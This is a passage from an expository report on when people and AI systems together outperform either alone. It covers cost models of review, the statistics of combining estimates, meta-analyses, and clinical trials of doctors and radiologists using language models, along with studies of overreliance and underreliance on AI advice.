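Here $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ the cost of the review, $w$ the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and $H$ the cost of an expert doing the task from scratch. On the 220 graded tasks, $H$ averaged $361 and $R$ was $86, while running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. With GPT-5's $w$ of 0.39, the total is about $307 per task, a modest saving of about $54. With the same costs and GPT-5.5's $w$ of 0.849, which counts ties as good enough, the total would fall to about $141, saving about $220.

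The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If one task in a hundred contains a serious error that an expert working alone would have avoided, and that error costs more than $22,000, there is no saving. Anna's error would cost her $37,500 if she had the full $250,000 gain and paid 15 percent tax on it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches all the work that needs redoing, but a reviewer could miss Anna's error because everything the agent told her about her two dates was correct.

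## What happens when a person and a system judge together

If a reviewer spots Anna's deadline, she gets better advice than the agent gave her. Otherwise, the review adds cost but no accuracy. When a person and a system assess the same case, the final answer is their joint judgement. The pair has complementarity if that judgement is more accurate than either would be alone. Most people who want to keep a human involved hope for this, but experiments have seldom found it.

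### When two estimates beat one

Suppose a surveyor and a system each estimate the cost of repairing a damaged house. Neither is biased, so over many houses their errors average zero. The standard deviation of the errors is $10,000 for the surveyor and $6,000 for the system. The correlation between their errors is 0.2, so they tend slightly to be wrong in the same direction, perhaps because neither can detect damp behind a wall.

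If the surveyor's estimate gets weight $w$ and the system's gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2\sigma_{person}^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_{system}^2 + 2w(1-w)\,\rho\,\sigma_{person}\,\sigma_{system}.$$

In a plain average, $w$ is 0.5 and the variance is 25 + 9 + 6 = 40. The typical error is the square root of that, about 6.3, so averaging is less accurate than ignoring the surveyor.

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight for the person:

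$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{system}^2 - \rho\,\sigma_{person}\,\sigma_{system}}{\sigma_{person}^2 + \sigma_{system}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{person}\,\sigma_{system}} = \frac{36-12}{136-24} \approx 0.21$$

With 21 percent of the weight on the surveyor, the error falls to about 5.6. The gain shrinks as the correlation rises.

| Correlation of errors | Error of a plain average | Surveyor's best weight | Error with the best weight |
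|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 26% | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 21% | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 14% | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 0% | 6.0 |

The surveyor deserves some weight only if the top of the fraction is positive, which means

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_{system}}{\sigma_{person}}.$$

To see why, consider the houses where the system's estimate is $1,000 too high. The surveyor's estimates for those houses are also too high, by an average of $\rho\,\sigma_{person}/\sigma_{system}$ thousand dollars. At a correlation of 0.2 that is $333, so moving the system's estimate towards the surveyor's brings it closer to the true value on average. At 0.6 it is $1,000, so the two estimates agree on average and comparing them doesn't reveal the system's error.

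This condition gets harder to meet as systems improve, even if the person gets no worse. If the system's error falls from 6 to 3, the correlation has to be below 0.3 instead of 0.6. At a correlation of 0.2, the surveyor's best weight is about 3 percent, and using it lowers the error only from 3.00 to 2.98. Once the system's error reaches 2, including the surveyor's estimate at that correlation no longer lowers the error at all. A person stays useful for longer if their errors are less correlated with the system's. Lower correlation comes mostly from knowing things the system doesn't, such as the patient's hoarse voice, and much less from being good at the same task.

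Studies of professionals are consistent with this. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, reviewed 44 articles and concluded that a person and a system together outperform either alone only when both perform at similar and high levels. In the surveyor example, with a correlation of 0.2, a plain average beats the system only if the surveyor's error is less than about 1.5 times the system's.

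The formula assumes that somebody knows the size of the errors and applies the same weight to every case. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so somebody has to choose between them. Knowing when to overrule the system then matters more, as with the 100 lung scans in the first section.

### What experiments find on average

The best-known summary of such experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, the system alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

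Pairs of a person and a system did considerably better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone ($g$) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Person better than system | +0.46 |
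| System better than person | −0.54 |

The higher of two measured scores is usually inflated by luck, so comparing the pair with it makes the pair look slightly worse than it should. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation when the system was stronger.

Whether the person or the machine was better at the task mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this may be because a person made the final decision, after seeing the machine's advice, in more than 95 percent of the systems. They suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore advice about it. They illustrate this with one set of experiments that kept the interface and the system's accuracy the same across different tasks.

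| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People working alone on the hotel reviews did little better than guessing. With the system's advice they improved a lot, but they overruled it often enough to do worse than the system did alone.

Most of those experiments predate current language models. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By late October, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). The second result rests on only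 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments had tested the AI alone.

The formula predicts that the shortfall will grow as systems improve and people do not, but the difference between −0.23 and −0.35 isn't enough to show that it has, because the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ. The analysis is limited to peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong. Still, the same pattern in two nearly separate sets of experiments is fairly good evidence that giving people a better adviser does not by itself produce complementarity.

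### Doctors working with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

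The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent when the researchers ran it three times on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to prompt the system well. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors had no training in prompting. If that were the whole explanation, better instructions and a better-designed tool should close the gap.

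Later trials have mostly found larger benefits for doctors. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a companion trial by many of the same researchers, tested doctors on what to do for a patient once the likely diagnosis is known. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) returned to diagnosis and had doctors paste the whole case into a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its answer with theirs. In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team gave 58 doctors 20 hours of training in using AI and spotting its mistakes before testing them, according to the team's university, LUMS. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5's suggestions to doctors, mostly French kidney specialists, after they had given their own answers.

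| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Companion trial, patient care | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 75% | 82% (doctor first), 85% (AI first) | 87% |
| Qazi's team, diagnosis | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | Higher than 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

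The scores are not comparable between rows because the cases and marking schemes differ. Everett and colleagues' abstract gives the model-alone score as 90 percent, not 87. Within each row, the doctors did better with the model than without it but did not beat the model alone. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found a significant benefit from access to GPT-4o.

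It is unclear why the later trials were more successful. Doctors in the patient-care trial spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers when they had GPT-4. Adjusting for answer length reduced their advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. Bentegeac and colleagues' comparison group had no other resources to consult, which made the AI's contribution look larger. Training probably helped in Pakistan, but that trial had no untrained group for comparison.

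The kidney trial shows most clearly how doctors lose accuracy when they judge together with a system. Its doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right to begin with, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

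There are also signs that complementarity is possible. Qazi's team found that doctors using GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone in 31 percent of cases, and Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. Some of these wins must be luck, because even the weaker of two competitors sometimes scores higher. But missing context is the kind of system error that a doctor would not also make.

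The design of a tool can destroy this advantage by making the person's and the system's errors more alike. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. But when the doctor went first, in the transcripts the model's analysis seemed to lean towards what the doctor had written. A second opinion that copies the first adds very little, so it is safer to withhold the doctor's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

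### Advice in real clinics

In all these trials, someone had already examined the patient and written up the findings. Two trials in African clinics tested the harder situation, where the model receives only what a health worker has managed to find out and record.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later rated the two versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

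The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the health workers did not detect significantly more of the conditions that laboratory tests found after revising their plans. Relying on expert reviewers who see only the paperwork is therefore risky, because a model can make a plan more complete and consistent without making it better for the patient.

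The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the clinic doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones, so in this setting, having a person decide what to accept did little to filter out bad advice.

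In Kenya the advice was better, but people often didn't take it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who also train for three years, to work with or without a model built into the patient records (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

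An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in the rest. The panel considered the officers' actions unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Like the kidney specialists, the officers left much sound advice unused, although the panel saw only the records and may have missed good reasons for ignoring an alert.

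### How radiologists weigh a machine's opinion

To find out why people combine judgements badly, researchers need to know how much weight a person gives the machine's judgement and how much they should give it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure both, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients.

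The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible abnormality, they moved a slider to show how probable they thought it was. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own probabilities towards those predictions. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve their accuracy, but part of that gain may come from how accuracy was defined, since the five chest radiologists whose judgements set the standard also had the history.

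To measure the weights, the researchers needed the same radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI. One group therefore read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another group read each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers then fitted an equation to the changes:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

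The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is not. The strength of the evidence is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and count only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The researchers estimated this added information from the readings made without AI, by checking how often the abnormality was present for different combinations of the radiologist's opinion and the AI's prediction.

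The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion ($b < d$), and they treated it as independent of that opinion even though both came largely from the same image.

An invented case shows how the two errors interact. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI then gives a prediction that, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. The radiologist gives it half weight ($b = 0.5$), which only doubles the odds, to 4 to 3, or 57 percent.

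| What the AI is responding to | Correct probability | Radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same shadow, so it adds nothing | 40% | 57% |
| Something the radiologist missed | 73% | 57% |

When the radiologist and the AI have both seen the same shadow, the radiologist counts it twice and may order a needless follow-up. When the AI has found something new, the radiologist gives it too little weight. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would help in the second case but do harm in the first.

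Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight cannot do harm by itself, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. Only double counting can make seeing the prediction harmful. The surveyor can make a similar mistake. If the surveyor assumes that their errors and the system's are uncorrelated when the correlation is really 0.6, the surveyor's estimate gets 26 percent of the weight when it should get none, and the joint error is 6.4 instead of 6.0.

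The experiment used an image classifier first described in 2019, which did not use the clinical history. A newer system that does would probably be more accurate, but its errors might also be more like a radiologist's. The radiologists had no chance to learn from experience which of the AI's predictions to believe, and some might have improved over months of working with it.

### Dividing the cases

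If people combine opinions badly, one solution is to have either a person or the AI judge each case alone. The researchers calculated whether a radiologist, the AI or both should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and it was rarely a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction.

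Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. The system is confident about 800 of them and uncertain about the other 200.

| | 800 confident cases | 200 uncertain cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 98% correct | 70% correct | 924 |
| Radiologist alone | 95% correct | 80% correct | 920 |
| System reads the confident cases, radiologist the rest | 98% correct | 80% correct | 944 |

Dividing the cases beats both. The radiologist reads only a fifth of the scans, and nobody has to weigh one opinion against another. If the system instead gives advice on every scan, the radiologist has to decide 1,000 times whether it is right. A radiologist who overruled it on 3 percent of the cases where the system was confident, and was wrong each time, would lose 24 correct answers, more than the 20 gained by dividing the cases.

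The split works only if the system's confidence identifies the cases where the person is better. If the system improves to 85 percent on the uncertain cases while the radiologist stays at 80, handing those cases to the radiologist makes the result worse. The split also leaves nobody to catch the mistakes the system makes when it is confident, 16 in this example. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans may perform worse on them than one who sees a normal mixture.

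Some direct evidence supports dividing the work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the predictions added almost nothing, which makes sense because uncertain predictions contain little information. People also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. The 2026 version of the paper explains that the task was online fact-checking, so the result may not carry over to medicine.

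Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. On average, the pairs in those three did slightly better than the person or machine alone, whichever was better, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work did significantly better than those that didn't, although the experiments may have differed in other ways. The cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the X-ray study, have since called for a "division of labor" in radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*.

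### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest test of dividing cases by risk is MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women having routine mammograms. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas.

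Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings them together with the trial's earlier reports.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
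| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, nearly all of it because of how cases were divided between one reader and two. If only a tenth of the mammograms get a second reader, instead of all of them, the number of readings falls by 45 percent.

Cancers found between screenings are the more informative measure because they include those that the readers missed. They were 12 percent less common with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. This met the trial's aim, which was to show that they did not become much more common. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent before the next appointment. Finding them earlier may save lives,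 or some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

MASAI is much better evidence than any of the trials with written cases, since the women were real patients and the follow-up could reveal missed cancers. But the AI both sorted the mammograms and advised the radiologists who read them, so the result does not show how much each role contributed. No group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial shows that one or two radiologists with AI can do better than two without it, but not whether they do better than the AI alone.

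## Trust, overreliance and underreliance

Good results depend on following correct advice and rejecting the rest, and people's trust in a system is a poor predictor of whether they do that. The kidney specialists rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected them, so more trust would have helped them. It would have done little for the health workers in Nigeria, who were barely better than chance at identifying the helpful recommendations.

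### Attitude and behaviour

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from a 2004 article on automation by Lee and See. By their definition, people trust an adviser if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They rely on it if they act on its advice. A bank customer may distrust the bank's adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser but turn down a particular recommendation.

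A questionnaire can measure trust, but it only roughly predicts reliance. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. High reported trust among a hospital's staff is therefore weak evidence that they use a new system's advice, and it does not show whether they use it well.

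Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Overreliance can also occur despite checking, since a doctor may examine a wrong diagnosis carefully and still find the argument for it convincing.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. It can cause underreliance, but people also ignore good advice from other people, so rejecting an algorithm's advice doesn't prove algorithm aversion. To test whether the source matters, researchers have to compare how people respond to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from a machine and when it is labelled as coming from a person. Sánchez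 describes an experiment that did this by giving doctors wrong advice. They lost about as much accuracy when they thought the advice came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system, so their overreliance had little to do with whether they thought the source was a machine.

### Two rates and 200 cases

To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer each question alone, then show them the system's advice and let them revise. They leave out the questions on which the person and the system already agree, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the advice. The other cases give two rates:

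- The switching rate covers cases where the person was wrong and the system right. It is the share in which the person moved to the system's answer.
- The holding rate covers cases where the person was right and the system wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a doctor and a system judge the same 200 cases. The doctor has a switching rate of 70 percent and a holding rate of 50 percent.

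| Who was right at first | Cases | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 | 130 |
| Only the system | 40 | 28 |
| Only the doctor | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 168 |

The doctor alone would have been right in 150 cases and the system alone in 170. With the system's advice, the doctor is right in 168 cases, 18 more than without it but 2 fewer than if the doctor had copied the system every time.

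Let $s$ be the switching rate and $h$ the holding rate. Compared with copying, the doctor loses $40(1-s)$ cases by rejecting good advice and saves $20h$ by rejecting bad advice. The pair beats the system only if

$$20h > 40(1-s).$$

If the doctor switches 70 percent of the time, they lose 12 cases and must hold firm in at least 13 of the 20, or 65 percent. If they still hold firm only 50 percent of the time, they must switch in at least 31 of the 40. A doctor who always chose correctly would reach 190.

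How many errors overreliance and underreliance each cause depends on how often the system is right, as well as on how often the doctor follows it. This doctor follows half of the wrong advice and rejects only 30 percent of the right advice, yet underreliance causes 12 errors and overreliance 10, because the system is right twice as often as the doctor when the two disagree. As systems improve and people don't, a larger share of the errors will come from underreliance. Overreliance may still be harder to forgive, because the doctor had the right answer and gave it up.

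A person can follow a system often without overrelying on it. This doctor's final answer matches the system's in at least 168 of the 200 cases, and only 10 of those matches are overreliance. If the doctor has no way to recognise the system's mistakes, the best policy is to copy it every time. Schemmer and colleagues cite an example from earlier automation research in which a machine is right 99 percent of the time and a person 50 percent. Their own standard is stricter, because they count reliance as appropriate only when the person and machine together outperform each of them alone, which copying can't achieve however good the system is.

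People also make some of the same mistakes as the system without seeing its suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The system produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of cases if they could see it and in 38.8 percent if they could not. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all of the 55.8 percent might have looked like overreliance. The best estimate of the system's influence is 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the system's maker.

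### Telling good advice from bad

The two rates need to be read together, because someone who never changes an answer has a perfect holding rate and someone who always copies the advice has a perfect switching rate. A more informative measure compares how often people switch when the advice is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) expresses this comparison as a ratio, where 1 means that people followed bad advice as often as good advice.

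Schemmer and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the participants saw only an AI system's verdict on each review, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced the verdict most. The researchers picked the 16 reviews so that the verdict was wrong for half of them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 16 written questions to each of 46 specialist doctors who assess skin disease. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer of a system called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook.

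| Task | Switched when advice was right | Switched when advice was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.1 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 1.3 |
| Skin disease, with citations | 64.3% | 35.4% | 1.8 |

The people who saw only the verdict kept their own answer in the face of 72 percent of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept 70 percent of their own wrong answers when the advice was right, so they seem to have been more stubborn than discerning.

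The skin doctors were much more selective, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They still did worse than CORA, which was right in about 87 percent of the same cases. They rejected its advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected them, and kept only 31 right answers by rejecting wrong advice. Some of their selectiveness may have come from doubt about their own answers rather than from judging the advice. People tend to feel less sure when they are wrong, so a doctor who switched whenever they felt unsure would also get a ratio above 1.

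Researchers disagree about how useful such measures are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations based on trust and reliance often miss when a system is useful to clinicians. For example, a wrong suggestion might remind a doctor to order the test that reveals the right diagnosis, but the two rates would not count this benefit.

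### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Good systems are rarely wrong, so researchers studying overreliance usually plant errors. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

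| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the mammogram correctly, but still got most of these mammograms wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

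The design probably exaggerates the problem. It compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. They also had good reason to trust the system, because it was right on the first ten mammograms. If its accuracy had been 70 percent from the start, as it was on the later mammograms, the chance of getting all ten right would have been only about 3 percent, so a sensible radiologist would have expected it to be much more accurate than that.

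A system can also mislead by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. This study includes an unaided comparison, so the loss came from using the system. However, the study was small, and the researchers included more AI errors than readers would normally encounter.

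Language models have produced similar results. In the summer of 2025, Qazi's team in Pakistan gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered evaluating its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for those who got the original recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20.

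That average includes the three cases with no planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among doctors who read the advice was probably larger.

The trial shows that AI training did not make doctors immune to flawed AI advice. It can't show whether training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

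In these experiments, between 30 and 50 percent of the advice was wrong, far more than doctors should see in practice. Real systems would therefore do less harm per hundred cases. But a doctor who sees one error a month may be less alert than one who has seen several in an hour, so doctors could be less likely to catch a given error in practice than in the laboratory.

### What makes people follow advice without judging it better

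An explanation can make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible, without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed both right and wrong advice by about the same amount. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is no clear difference. Overall, explanations improved people's choices by 2 to 4 points. Following more of the advice improves results whenever most of it is right, even if people are no better at spotting the errors.

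Some explanations raise the risk of overreliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples gave a higher switching rate than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and a lower holding rate than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, ranging from almost no difference to large ones. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

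Citations seem safer because a doctor can read the source. Chanda and colleagues asked the skin doctors whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Holding rate | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

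When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent otherwise, so it made sense to give more weight to answers that looked well supported. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the doctors often didn't notice when this happened.

The holding rates are based on only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the citations after seeing the answer, so some may have rated a citation generously because they already found the answer convincing. To find out whether citations cause overreliance, researchers would have to attach good and bad citations to the same answers at random.

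Confident wording is a plausible cause of overreliance, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly with generative models. A stated probability, unlike confident wording, can be accurate or inaccurate. If a system is right in only 70 percent of the cases where it states 90 percent confidence, its users will defer too much even if they read the number correctly.

People also check less when checking is hard or when they have too much else to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention and found it strongest under a heavy mental load. Automation bias can occur without time pressure, though. The doctors in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed planted errors.

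*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Even a careful reviewer who agreed with the correct part of Anna's tax advice might therefore not notice the missing deadline.

### Making people answer first

A person who commits to an answer before seeing the system's answer has to do at least some independent thinking. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and similar ones, which they called cognitive forcing. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but people liked the most effective designs least.

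Later trials with doctors suggest that the protection is partial. The kidney specialists answered first and almost never gave up a right answer, but they also rejected much of the good advice. The skin doctors also answered first, but abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Neither trial had a group that saw the advice from the start, so neither can show what answering first changed. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no visible benefit to doctors from answering first.

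One reason may be that the remedy makes people keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. In the example with 200 cases, suppose answering first made the doctor keep a right answer against wrong advice 80 percent of the time instead of 50, but give up a wrong answer for right advice only 55 percent of the time instead of 70. The doctor would get 16 of these cases right instead of 10 by keeping the first answer, but only 22 instead of 28 by switching. The total number of correct answers would still be 168, but a study that measured only overreliance would show an improvement.

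Answering before seeing the advice also takes time, because the person has to do the whole task on every case. That is reasonable for a cancer diagnosis but would defeat the purpose of a system meant to save work. Schemmer and colleagues' method requires a first answer, so every experiment that uses it studies people who already have this protection. Overreliance may be worse in ordinary use, where the advice often appears at once.

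### Making advice cheap to check

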